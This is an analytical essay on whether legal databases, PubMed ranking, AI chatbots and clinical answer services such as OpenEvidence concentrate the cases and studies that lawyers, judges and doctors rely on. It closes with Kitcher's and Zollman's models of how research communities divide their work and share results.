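Citations also affect rankings in other legal databases. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab reports that Lexis Advance, a later version of Lexis, takes account of a case's "landmarkness", and that its rival Fastcase uses citation counts as one of sixteen ranking factors. This makes a ranking feedback loop possible in law, but nobody outside the companies knows how much weight these factors carry.

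The Lab also describes a comparison by researchers at the University of Cincinnati, who searched for cases on antitrust and market power. Westlaw and Lexis returned the classic cases. A topic model, which maps statistical relationships among words, returned cases that were not considered classics but had influenced practising lawyers. This result is consistent with the databases favouring landmark cases, but the comparison covered only one subject.

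### Court citations before and after computers

If indexes had confined lawyers to certain cases, or if search engines do so now, court citations should have changed when research moved online. *Assessing the Influence of Computer-Assisted Legal Research* (Hellyer, 2005) collected commentators' predictions about how computers would affect the number, age and type of sources courts cite, then checked them against California Supreme Court opinions. The data did not support the predictions.

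That result doesn't show whether citations became concentrated on fewer cases. A court could cite as many cases as before, of the same age and type, but keep drawing them from a smaller set.

Kirschenfeld and Chew (2021), in *Citation Stickiness, Computer-Assisted Legal Research, and the Universe of Thinkable Thoughts*, came closer to measuring homogenization. They call a citation "sticky" if it appears in both the court's opinion and at least one side's brief. The opinions in 325 federal cases from 2017 cited 7,552 cases, 49% of which had appeared in a brief. The judges and their clerks must have found the rest in other ways.

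They then compared decisions from 1957, 1987 and 2017 by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 1957, courts and parties agreed less about which cases were relevant than they did in the two later years. This is evidence against the claim that West's printed index made legal thinking uniform, because agreement should then have been strong in 1957, when lawyers and judges worked only from print.

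We would also see this pattern if digital search had made people's choices more alike, but there are more ordinary explanations. A longer brief gives the court more cases to repeat. A clerk can now open every case in a brief with a click, whereas in 1957 someone had to fetch each volume from a shelf. Agreement within a dispute also doesn't imply agreement across disputes, because judges might accept more of what the parties cite while the parties in different disputes cite increasingly different cases.

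### Fifty searches in six databases

Mart tested whether six legal databases (Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Casetext and Ravel) return the same cases for the same search terms. Each database holds nearly all the reported decisions of a given federal court, and Mart limited every search to one jurisdiction, so differences in the results came almost entirely from the algorithms. Rankings are harder to compare across scientific search engines because their collections differ.

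The fifty searches were simple strings of keywords, such as "administrative search 4th amendment warrant requirement". Law students recorded the top ten results for each search in each database, 3,000 in all, and judged whether each case would help someone researching the question.

| Number of databases with the case in their top ten | Share of results |
|---|---|
| One | 40% |
| Two | 25% |
| Three | 15% |
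| Four | 9.5% |
| Five or six | about 7% (probably) |

Accounts of the last figure differ, including Mart's own. The paper's introduction says that all six databases returned about 7% of the cases. Its results section says that slightly less than 7% appeared "in five databases and in six databases", which could mean 7% for the two groups together or for each. Above the Law, a legal news site, took it to mean 7% for each. Mart's *Research Algorithms Have A Point of View*, an article for Colorado lawyers, gives the figure for cases in "five or six databases". *Results may vary in legal research databases*, which Mart wrote for the ABA Journal, gives one version on its first page and the other on its second.

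The shares add up to about 96% if the two groups together make up 7%, and about 103% if each group makes up 7%, so the totals don't settle which reading is right. "Five or six" is the most likely reading because Mart used it when restating the result. Someone could check this against Mart's public data. Very few cases appeared in nearly every database on any reading.

Even Westlaw and Lexis Advance, the two oldest services, had only 28% of their top ten results in common.

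Some of this variety came from irrelevant results. The students judged 67% of Westlaw's results relevant and 57% of Lexis Advance's, but only 40% to 45% of those from the other four databases. Databases that return different irrelevant cases will overlap less, but that variety doesn't help their users. However, the students agreed only moderately with one another about relevance, and they weren't specialists in the areas of law they were judging.

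Results also changed over time. Mart ran one search, "right to receive information", in four of the databases in 2013 and again in 2016. Google Scholar returned the same ten cases in a slightly different order, and all ten were US Supreme Court decisions. Westlaw returned seven of its original ten, Lexis three and Fastcase none. Most of the new results were cases that had already been available in 2013, so the algorithms must have changed.

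The fifty searches date from 2015, and every provider has changed its algorithm since then. LexisNexis also bought Ravel in 2017, which left fewer independent providers.

### When everyone uses the same database

Mart's result shows that the tools differ, not that lawyers using the same tool see different cases. Based on the shares in the table, the six top-ten lists for an average search contained roughly 37 different cases. Six lawyers who each ran that search in a different database would see all 37 between them, whereas six who typed the same words into Westlaw would see the same ten.

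In practice, lawyers type different words and search more than once. Mart mentions an experiment in which one researcher entered ten searches in seven minutes looking for a case. In a 2018 survey that the Harvard Library Innovation Lab cites, most respondents used more than one database. But they were librarians, researchers and senior professionals, who may have access to more databases than a lawyer in a small practice.

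*Where U.S. Judges Find the Law* reports that some states contract with only one of the two main legal databases for their courts. Every judge in such a state may then depend on the same search ranking, creating an algorithmic monoculture across a whole court system.

In litigation, each side pays lawyers who have good reason to look for cases the other side left out, a safeguard that science lacks. It is weaker if both sides use the same database, because they and the judge may then all miss the same case.

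Lawyers also reuse citations without searching for them. *From Builders to Editors* notes that they were taking citations from earlier memos, motions and briefs long before ChatGPT. Scientists copy references in a similar way.

### Wikipedia and the Irish courts

A randomised experiment offers the best evidence that what people find online affects which cases judges cite, though it tested Wikipedia rather than a legal research tool. Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues (*Trial by Internet*, 2022) chose Ireland because Wikipedia had articles on only nine Irish Supreme Court decisions in early 2019. They had law students and faculty write articles on 154 more, then published a random half and held back the rest. Thompson had earlier tested Wikipedia's influence on scientists in a similar way.

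To make the two groups alike, the researchers paired cases from the same year and area of law that had similar citation records and press coverage. One student usually wrote the Wikipedia articles for both cases in a pair, and the researchers randomly chose which one to put online. Searching for a case by name on Google, Bing or DuckDuckGo almost always brought up its published article first.

Publishing an article about a case increased citations to that case by 0.064 a month, or 39% of the average before the experiment. At that rate, a case that judges had cited about twice a year would gain about three more citations every four years. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.026).

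| Type of citation | Change per case per month | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All citations | +0.064 | Yes |
| By the High Court | +0.050 | Yes |
| Positive (for example, following the case) | +0.023 | Yes |
| Neutral (for example, discussing it) | +0.036 | No |
| Negative (for example, declining to apply it) | Near zero | No |

Nearly all the effect came from the High Court, where many cases begin. In the later journal version, *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (2024), Thompson, Luo and colleagues found the effect only there. They suggest that High Court judges rely more on Wikipedia because they have heavier caseloads and less time. That is plausible, but a court that issues more judgments also produces more citations, which makes an effect easier to detect.

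The wording of judgments changed too. Judgments that cited a case with a published article resembled that article more closely than expected from the comparison group. The articles and judgments might have quoted the same passages of the original decision, so the researchers removed the quotations from the articles and repeated the analysis. The effect remained, which suggests that some of the students' own ways of explaining a case entered the judgments.

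It is less certain who was reading Wikipedia. Lawyers could have used the articles to write their arguments, and judges could then have taken the cases and wording from those arguments. Thompson and colleagues think the judges or their clerks read the articles themselves. They argue that if only the lawyers had read them, both sides would have cited more of these cases, and judges would have followed some and rejected others. Negative citations should then have risen as well as positive ones.

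This argument is weaker than it looks because only 2% of all citations were negative. A 39% increase in those would add about one negative citation a year across all 77 published cases, far too few to detect. Thompson and colleagues say they can "conclusively reject" an equal effect on positive and negative citations, but their p-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiment shows that Wikipedia influenced judgments, but it doesn't show how.

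It also doesn't show whether citations became more concentrated. The researchers chose cases that judges already cited fairly often, because a change in citations to rarely cited cases would have been too hard to measure. They also didn't report whether the additional citations replaced others. If a judge cited a published case instead of its unpublished twin, the total number of citations would stay the same, but the comparison would count the switch twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other.

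In ordinary use, Wikipedia's effect on how concentrated citations are would depend on which cases volunteers write about. If they start with famous cases, as seems likely, their articles will add to the advantage those cases already have. A project that covered neglected decisions could reduce that advantage.

### Language models and case law

Language models are most accurate about famous scientific papers, and the same should be true of famous cases. Dahl and colleagues found in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) that the models of the time made fewer errors about prominent cases. Those models are now obsolete, and the study tested their accuracy, not which cases they would recommend. But if a lawyer had asked one of them for cases and deleted the invented ones, the rest would probably have been mostly well known, as with scientific references.

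Legal AI tools can search a case database before they answer, which should reduce hallucinations (made-up content). Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, describes two tests with conflicting results on how well this works. In a comparison by Peoples, every tool produced at most one hallucination except Lexis+ AI, which had a hallucination rate of 57%. Magesh and colleagues had earlier tested mostly specialised legal tools, in May 2024, and found that Lexis+ AI had the lowest hallucination rate.

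A tool can send every user to the same few cases even if it never invents one, and hallucination tests cannot detect this. An assistant that searches a legal database may also favor landmark cases because the database's search results do.

Researchers could adapt Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment with scientific papers to test whether legal assistants favour the same cases, but they would need to separate binding decisions from persuasive ones. Every competent assistant should cite binding decisions, so agreement on those would not be a concern. Agreement on the same five persuasive decisions out of fifty equally useful ones would be evidence of homogenization.

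Even that experiment would not show what lawyers and judges go on to cite. Mart recorded only what databases displayed. Hellyer, and Kirschenfeld and Chew, recorded what courts cited, but not how judges had found the cases. Only the Wikipedia experiment connects what a source displayed with what courts cited.

Court records could help fill this gap for databases. When judges cite a decision that has no printed volume and page number, they usually give the database's identifier, which contains "WL" for Westlaw or "LEXIS" for Lexis. *Where U.S. Judges Find the Law* uses these identifiers to work out which service a court relies on. If a state moved its courts from one service to the other, researchers could use the identifiers to confirm the switch, then compare the courts' citations before and after it with those in states that did not switch. A change in how often judges cited the same persuasive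 cases would be good evidence that the database had influenced them.

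## Do medical search tools narrow the studies doctors and researchers rely on?

Medical researchers search the literature to write papers, and clinicians search it to decide how to treat patients. Anyone can count the studies in a researcher's reference list, but a clinician's reading usually leaves no public record. A researcher writing about a drug should know about the trials that found no benefit, while a doctor with only ten minutes may do best to read one good summary. If thousands of doctors read the same summary, their reading is highly concentrated, but this is a problem only if the summary is wrong or incomplete.

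### How PubMed ranks studies

Both groups use PubMed, the free database of the US National Library of Medicine. It used to list the newest articles first. In June 2017 it introduced a relevance ranking called Best Match, which later became the default. Fiorini, Canese and colleagues (2018), in *Best Match*, explain its two steps:

1. PubMed finds the articles that match the query and scores them with BM25, a standard formula based on how often the search terms appear and how rare they are.
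2. A machine-learning model re-sorts the top 500, using signals such as an article's age, its type, how close together the search terms appear and how often people have used it.

*Towards PubMed 2.0* puts the number of signals at over 150, including how many times readers have viewed the abstract.

PubMed's developers had no large set of searches for which experts had marked the relevant articles, so they trained the search model on users' clicks from 46,000 different queries, treating each clicked article as relevant. This creates a feedback loop in which clicks, rather than citations, influence which articles users see and click next. Clinicians' clicks can also affect what researchers find, because the model learns from everyone who uses PubMed.

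Over 80% of clicks went to the first page, which showed 20 results, so an article on the second page had little chance of being clicked. Suppose two equally useful articles each appear in 1,000 searches, one in first place and the other in tenth. The first gets 200 clicks and the second gets 40. A model that learns from the raw counts will score the first article as far more relevant, although they differ only in position. Fiorini and colleagues acknowledge that their training data did not correct for the effect of position, and say they were experimenting with ways to do so.

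They also tested Best Match on real users for about three months in 2017. Best Match handled a quarter of the searches sorted by relevance, and PubMed's older formula handled the rest. Users clicked on a first-page result in 39% of searches with Best Match and 36% with the older formula. The figure for date order was 32%, but people who sort by date may be looking for different things. More clicks suggest that users more often found something worth opening, but the test did not show whether they opened a wider or narrower range of articles.

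Sorting by date puts every new article at the top of the results, whoever wrote it, until newer ones push it down. Best Match can keep the same article on the first page for years, so it may well have concentrated reading on fewer articles. However, publication date is one of the strongest signals in its ranking, which works against this concentration. So does the variety of PubMed queries, over 87% of which are unique. Specific queries give obscure pages a better chance of ranking first, as Fortunato and colleagues argued about the web.

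PubMed chooses its list of similar articles by comparing the words in titles and abstracts, along with the subject headings assigned to each article, and gives rare words more weight. It ignores clicks and citations. Two trials of one drug for one disease will share most of their vocabulary whether or not the drug worked, so someone reading a famous positive trial may find a neglected negative one in the list. The list could still make people's reading more alike, since everyone who opens the famous trial sees the same suggestions.

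### How a weak claim gained authority

Authors can narrow the evidence they cite even without a recommendation tool. *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009), by the neurologist Steven Greenberg, traces how this happened with one claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that slowly weakens the muscles. The claim was that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the muscles. Greenberg found 242 papers that addressed the claim and 675 citations among them that concerned it.

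Some laboratory papers supported the claim, while others reported data that weakened or contradicted it. The supportive papers received 94% of the citations to this evidence.

Greenberg also found that reviews and other papers with no relevant data repeated the claim and cited each other, so the number of papers that seemed to back it grew much faster than the evidence. Some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were established fact. A newcomer would have found the claim in many papers, usually with references, but would have had to follow those references back to the laboratory work to see how weak the support was.

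Greenberg studied a single claim about a disease that Greenberg also researched. The case shows the distortion that selective citation can cause but not how often it occurs, though *Micropublications*, a proposal for linking scientific claims to their evidence, treats it as common.

Authors may cite selectively without noticing. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* gives an example from its author's own talks, which regularly cited three twin studies that all found that genes contribute strongly to children's language disorders. For a year or two, the author didn't mention a fourth study that found something very different, despite knowing the results and having collaborated with the people who ran it.

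Researchers in Greenberg's network largely ignored the critical papers without any help from a recommender, and a tool trained on their citations would learn to omit those papers too. If it suggested only the supportive papers, it would match 94% of the citations to original evidence. Recommenders are usually tested against existing reference lists, so this tool would score very well, and higher than one that suggested the critical papers. A tool that compares text would probably be better at finding the critical papers, because they were about the same protein in the same muscles as the supportive ones.

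### Positive studies get more citations

Positive studies are also cited more often in other areas of medicine. *Selective citation in scientific literature* examined research on the health effects of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Studies with positive results were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as negative ones, and the difference remained after the researchers left out the most cited studies. The paper compares this result with a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies from several mostly biomedical fields. In that analysis, statistically significant findings also had about 1.5 times the chance of being cited. The pooled figure is not specific to clinical trials.

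The meta-analysis also found that authors' stated conclusions affected citation more than the statistical significance of their data did. This suggests that many people cite a study for what its authors say it found, so a confident conclusion may attract citations that the data do not justify.

The gap was much larger among trials of tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in people who had just had a stroke. *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* compared eight major trials. Those that found a significant benefit received more than three times as many citations as neutral trials and nearly ten times as many as negative ones. With only eight trials, one famous trial could account for much of the difference. A trial that establishes a treatment is also cited by papers that merely mention the treatment, so the ratio does not measure bias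 alone.

Even so, the ratio affects what readers find. Suppose there is one trial of each kind, with 30, 10 and 3 citations. Someone who follows one of these citations at random has a 70% chance of reaching the positive trial and a 7% chance of reaching the negative one. A tool that ranks by citations alone will always put the positive trial first.

### The systematic review as a defence

Medical researchers already use systematic reviews to guard against selective reading. Before searching, reviewers write down their question and the rules for which studies are eligible. They then search several databases with broad queries, and usually also check trial registers and reference lists. Normally at least two people compare the results with the eligibility rules. The reviewers publish their search strategy so that others can repeat it. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces many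 of these reviews, also lists excluded studies and the reasons for excluding them.

A systematic review largely removes the effect of ranking, because the reviewers go through all the results, regardless of where PubMed ranked them or how often they have been cited. In the example above, each of the three trials would appear once in the review, and its influence on the result would depend mainly on its size and quality. A systematic review can still miss trials with unpublished results, and two teams may judge a borderline study differently.

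The defence would weaken if reviewers replaced the exhaustive search with an AI tool that returns a selection of studies. Several tests have compared the two methods. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* used Elicit, an AI search tool for research papers, to look for the studies in four systematic reviews on glaucoma, an eye disease. Elicit found 15 of the 30 studies in the first review, 2 of 32 in the second, 6 of 14 in the third and 3 of 30 in the fourth, about a quarter of the total.

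Elicit can also find studies that a conventional search misses. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* examined four cases, and in each one Elicit found eligible studies that the original authors had not included. The researchers concluded that Elicit could help with a conventional search but might not be ready to replace it.

### What chatbots leave out

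Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer tools in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* They asked three chatbots with web search the questions from 20 Cochrane reviews published in 2026. The prompts requested individual studies and told the chatbots not to use existing reviews. They also presented the user as a patient, a clinician or a researcher. Each prompt was run four times, which gave 720 answers.

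| Chatbot | Studies per answer | Share of the review's studies found | Similarity of repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8 | 63.1% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 37.0% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 17.3% | 0.56 |
| All three | 10.7 | 39.2% | – |

The last column compares which of the review's studies appeared in repeated answers, with 1 meaning exactly the same ones each time. The chatbots differ partly because they listed different numbers of studies. Gemini, for example, could not have found 30 of the review's studies when it listed only four. The prompts did not ask for every study, and the researchers used the ordinary chat modes instead of deep research modes. The results therefore reflect what people get from an everyday question more than what these systems could find if asked to be exhaustive.

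The chatbots gave users who said they were researchers 42.8% of the review's studies, compared with 38.6% for clinicians and 36.1% for patients. So a doctor and a researcher who ask the same question may see slightly different evidence, though the choice of chatbot made a much bigger difference.

Liu and colleagues pooled all the answers and found that the chatbots had identified 328 of the 442 studies at least once. The studies they never found were older, smaller (a median of 97 participants versus 195) and less cited (2.33 citations per year versus 5.50). Because larger trials also tend to be better known, the researchers used a regression to separate the effects of these characteristics. Each doubling of a trial's size raised its odds of being found by 50%. The effect of citations was no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.057), so the test does not rule out a popularity bias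 like the one other studies found when models listed references from memory.

Favouring large trials is partly sensible because their results are more precise, but a reviewer has to find a small trial before giving it less weight. A search that misses studies at random makes the review less certain, and one that tends to miss a particular kind of study may also bias it. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the chatbots found positive trials more often than negative ones, which would be the most useful comparison with the stroke trials.

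The chatbots also tended to find the same studies. Gemini found 119 of the 442 across all its answers, and the other two chatbots both found 107 of those 119. If each chatbot had drawn its total at random from the 442, all three would have shared only about 44. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the homogenization, because some reviews cover studies that are easy for anyone to find. Still, a doctor who checks Gemini's answer against the other two will mostly find the same studies, and that agreement does little to reveal the 114 studies that all three missed.

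Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) compared PubMed with AI tools in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*. They searched for research on cardiac resynchronisation therapy, a pacemaker treatment for heart failure, and looked at up to ten top results per query.

| Tool | Median citations of the articles found | Median impact factor of their journals |
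|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 31 | 5.3 |
| Scite | 45 | 5.9 |
| Elicit | 97 | 7.4 |
| Consensus | 102 | 7.4 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 130 | 7.7 |

The articles ChatGPT-5 found had about four times as many citations as those PubMed found, although they were of similar age. Three specialists who did not know which tool had found each article rated 90% of ChatGPT-5's results as relevant, the highest share of any tool. The specialists may have recognised the famous trials, which could have raised their ratings, but popularity and relevance probably go together to some extent in a field with a few landmark trials.

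ChatGPT-5 did less well against systematic reviews. Di Febo and colleagues asked it for the same number of clinical studies as four reviews contained, 59 in total. It found 25 of them and missed 34, including seven that the specialists considered key references. Because the list had a fixed length, each study it named from outside the reviews left less room for the studies in them, so it may have been able to find some of the studies it missed. Seven of the studies it found outside the reviews were also key references. But ten of its references did not exist, nearly all of them on a new topic that required a long list.

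### AI answer services for clinicians

Doctors seldom have time for an exhaustive search, so many now ask an AI service for an answer with references. The largest body of evidence on this practice is about OpenEvidence, which is free for verified clinicians in the United States and earns money from advertising. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the number of clinicians using it each month grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over that time, 950,000 American doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners sent it 270 million queries. About half were about clinical decisions, particularly treatment.

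These figures come from a study in *JAMA*, a leading medical journal. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article about the study, points out that three of the study's authors work for the company and that JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company. Usage may grow further, because the company began offering US hospitals free integration with their patient record systems in December 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

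OpenEvidence's agreements with publishers could affect which studies doctors see. In February 2025, OpenEvidence (2025) announced it would receive everything the *New England Journal of Medicine* and its sister publications had published since 1990. *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026) lists later deals with the JAMA Network, Wiley, Cochrane and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which publishes cancer guidelines. A system that can search the full text of one journal but only the abstracts of another has more chances to find a relevant passage in the first.

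An academic quoted in AusDoc's *JAMA and NEJM back $1.5 billion AI ‘that cannot hallucinate’* worried about bias when OpenEvidence had announced deals with only two journal groups. The later deals, especially those with Wiley and Cochrane, should reduce that problem but not remove it. Nobes, Sanders and colleagues raise two questions in *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* but don't report findings on either. They ask whether OpenEvidence's answers can represent all the evidence without access to every journal. They also ask whether its preference for guidelines, systematic reviews and large trials makes it undervalue studies of routine care.

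The company does show users journal prestige. OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* describes three labels for references: "Highly Relevant", "Top Journal" and "New Research", the last for work less than a year old. A good five-year-old study from a little-known journal can earn only the first. The labels may affect which studies doctors open, though they don't prove that prestige affects which ones the system selects. GRADE, a standard method for judging how certain a body of evidence is, is a better guide to quality than a journal's name. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the company added a feature in July 2026 that uses GRADE to grade evidence.

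The largest test of OpenEvidence's references is *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026). It examined all 4,979 references in the tool's answers to 150 standard prompts, about 33 per prompt, and found no confirmed fabrications. Most references were recent and high-impact, and they clustered in particular journals more strongly in some specialties than in others. This clustering doesn't show whether citations concentrate on particular studies, since 100 references to one journal could point to 100 different articles.

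Martyniuk and McNeil asked OpenEvidence about cervical screening guidelines and compared the answer with the top article in UpToDate, a reference work that medical experts write and update. OpenEvidence gave 13 references in April 2026 and 23 in May, while the UpToDate article had 74. About half of OpenEvidence's references were from the past two years, compared with 22% of UpToDate's. American sources made up 92% of the April list, 83% of the May list and 68% of UpToDate's. The comparison covers only one question, and a question about current guidelines should produce recent references. But Martyniuk and McNeil note that OpenEvidence's answers are often written for doctors in the United States unless users say they practise elsewhere.

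OpenEvidence cites fewer sources than UpToDate here, so doctors who switch to it could each see fewer studies. As a group, though, they could see more distinct studies, because OpenEvidence's answers vary with the wording of the question and from one run to the next. Everyone who opens an UpToDate article sees the same 74 references, and UpToDate's editors cite only a small fraction of the new research in each specialty.

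No published study seems to have measured whether medical search tools narrow the studies doctors and researchers rely on. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* reviewed 11 evaluations of OpenEvidence, which assessed how well it answers clinical questions and supports decisions. To measure narrowing, researchers would need to put many doctors' real questions to OpenEvidence and UpToDate, then compare how often each tool's answers cited the same studies. They could also check whether a journal's share of references rose after its publisher signed an agreement with OpenEvidence, though only the company has records of its earlier answers.

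Doctors are least likely to notice a missing study when they ask about something outside their own field. *OpenEvidence* puts the share of such questions at 35% to 88%, depending on the doctor's specialty.

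## When does concentration harm a body of knowledge?

Citation records can show that a field relies on fewer works, but not whether it learns less as a result. Philosophers of science have mostly studied that question with mathematical models of research communities. In some models, a community does best when its members agree quickly. In others, it does better if some members keep disagreeing for a while.

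### What a field gains from concentration

No one can read everything, so researchers need some way to choose what to read. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 20 of them important, and each researcher has time for 50. Fifty papers picked at random will include one important paper on average. If 12 of the important papers are among the 50 most cited, a researcher who reads those 50 will find all 12 and miss the other eight.

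Varga mentions a stronger version of this argument, in which the average paper adds almost nothing to scientific progress. If so, concentration helps a field identify and agree on important findings sooner, and the field loses little by citing a narrow set of papers.

Dunivin and Smaldino, who criticize popularity rankings, accept that a canon gives researchers a shared vocabulary and helps large communities coordinate their work. They want to reduce the inequality between papers without removing it. Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that slow agreement also has drawbacks. Whatever keeps scientists working on different theories can delay their agreement on a successful one, and in medicine, patients might get the worse treatment in the meantime.

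All this assumes that citations go to the important papers. Dunivin and Smaldino describe a music experiment in which listeners were far more likely to play songs advertised on the site's landing page, largely regardless of quality. Researchers probably judge papers more carefully than listeners judge songs, but papers that came first on arXiv's list by accident also gained citations. Even if everyone judged every paper correctly, a field could still have reason to keep some people working on less promising ideas.

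### Backing the less promising method

The philosopher Philip Kitcher made that argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), a paper about how a scientific community should divide its work. He begins with phlogiston, a substance that 18th-century chemists believed burning materials gave off. He imagines that at noon on 23 April 1787 an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier shifts the evidence from 51:49 in favour of phlogiston to 51:49 against. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all switch sides that afternoon. Each is acting rationally, but nobody is left working on a theory that still has a 49% chance of being true.

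Kitcher thinks a community may benefit from a stubborn minority even when the evidence favors the majority. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that continents could not move. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than everyone giving up.

To show when a split pays, Kitcher describes chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. If $n$ chemists use method $i$, its chance of success is

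$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

where $p_i$ is the chance with unlimited workers and $k$ determines how quickly extra workers help. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add up. Suppose there are ten chemists, $p_1$ is 0.6, $p_2$ is 0.3 and $k$ is 0.2.

| Chemists on the better method | Chemists on the other method | Chance that the community succeeds |
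|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 52% |
| 9 | 1 | 56% |
| 7 | 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 5 | 57% |
| 0 | 10 | 26% |

The community does best with three chemists on the worse method, and even an equal split beats having everyone on the better method. The tenth chemist on the better method adds only 1.8 percentage points, because nine others are already using it, while the first chemist on the worse method adds 5.4 points.

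In this model, a split is worthwhile when $\ln p_1 - \ln p_2 < kN$, where $N$ is the number of chemists. A split is therefore more likely to be worthwhile if the community is large, if extra workers make a difference quickly, or if the methods are almost equally promising. With only three chemists in the example, all of them should use the better method.

Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. One maverick working alone on such a method is almost useless, and a whole laboratory may have to switch to it together. By the same reasoning, a few scattered citations may do nothing for a neglected idea if no group takes it up.

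For rival theories, Kitcher derives a different condition. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that each theory is true, with $q_1$ the larger. Everyone backing the true theory from the start is worth $u_1$, and everyone backing the false one costs the same amount. Settling the question by developing both theories is worth a smaller amount, $u_2$. If $p$ is the chance that the true theory overcomes its current problems once enough people work on it, the community should split when

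$$p\,u_2 > (q_1 - q_2)\,u_1$$

At 51:49, a split pays if $p\,u_2$ is more than 2% of $u_1$. At 90:10, it has to be more than 80%.

Ambition can lead scientists to divide themselves usefully between methods. Suppose ten chemists can each choose one of two methods for finding the structure. Whoever finds it wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning. If all ten use the better method, each has a 5.2% chance. A chemist who switches to the other method raises their own chance to 5.4%, and after that nobody else gains by switching. The resulting split of nine and one achieves about half of the possible improvement.

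Kitcher's model is about what scientists work on, not what they cite. But a chemist is unlikely to take up a method without finding any papers about it, so a recommender that left out the less popular method would weaken the incentive to try something few others are trying.

### Too much communication

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, looked for a way to preserve diversity without relying on ambition. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007), scientists always work on whatever they think best, and only the amount they hear from each other changes. An example with four medical researchers shows how hearing more can do harm:

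1. A new treatment really is better than the old one, but the researchers don't know this. They put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66.
2. The two who think it is probably better test it. The other two continue with the old treatment, which everyone understands so well that using it provides no new information.
3. By bad luck, both tests count slightly against the new treatment. Each result had a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.
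4. All four hear both results and update their beliefs to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46.
5. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it again and the mistake is permanent.

If the most optimistic researcher had heard only their own result, their belief would have fallen to 0.56. They would have run another test, which might have corrected the error.

Zollman then simulated groups of three to ten researchers. In a "cycle", each researcher hears only from two neighbours. A "wheel" adds one researcher who is connected to everyone, and in a "complete" network everyone hears from everyone. The cycle settled on the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest, then the wheel, then the cycle. Among all possible networks of six researchers, those with fewer connections were generally slower but more reliable,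 because a run of unlucky results stayed in one part of the network.

Diversity helps in these simulations only if it is temporary, since the researchers eventually have to agree. Stubborn researchers can also preserve it, but if they are poorly connected as well, they may never agree.

### How general is the effect?

Zollman's result depends on the choice between treatments being very hard. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner reran the simulations under other conditions (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2016). In Zollman's original settings, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With six researchers who each test 1,000 patients per round, the cycle's advantage in reliability shrinks to about two percentage points if the new treatment works 51% of the time, and effectively disappears at 53%.

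Larger groups also benefit less from limited communication. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, researchers in the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs, and those in the cycle found it in every run. But the complete network took an average of 20 rounds, compared with 1,977 for the cycle.

Limited communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, little data and almost no difference between the options. Rosenstock and colleagues add that a real community can't tell in advance whether it meets these conditions, because the difference between the options is what it is trying to measure. Adding researchers or collecting more data would also improve reliability, and would slow learning less than limiting communication does. Rosenstock and colleagues accept that temporary diversity helps, a result that holds across many models.

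Zollman's more recent review, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), likewise concludes that diversity matters for hard problems but makes little difference to easy ones. It also describes laboratory experiments in which groups sometimes solved hard search problems better when their members saw less of each other's work.

Historical evidence is weaker. The standard example is the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Palmer, examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, using a method that couldn't detect the relevant kind. The usual account is that his study was so widely read that it ended research on bacteria. Doctors blamed acid until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium that causes most ulcers.

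In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and found hardly any active research on the bacterial theory, so the paper can't have been the main reason researchers abandoned it. Radomski and colleagues argue that other examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find, partly because a widely read mistake also has more readers who might notice it. The ulcer case still shows that a field can neglect a correct theory for decades, but it doesn't show that too much communication caused the neglect.

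### Is a recommender a connection or a shared prior?

A search engine that shows everyone the same famous papers resembles the researcher at the centre of Zollman's wheel. In the model, though, a connection only adds evidence. Real researchers have limited time, so opening a recommended paper leaves them less time for others. A recommender can therefore strengthen some connections while weakening the rest.

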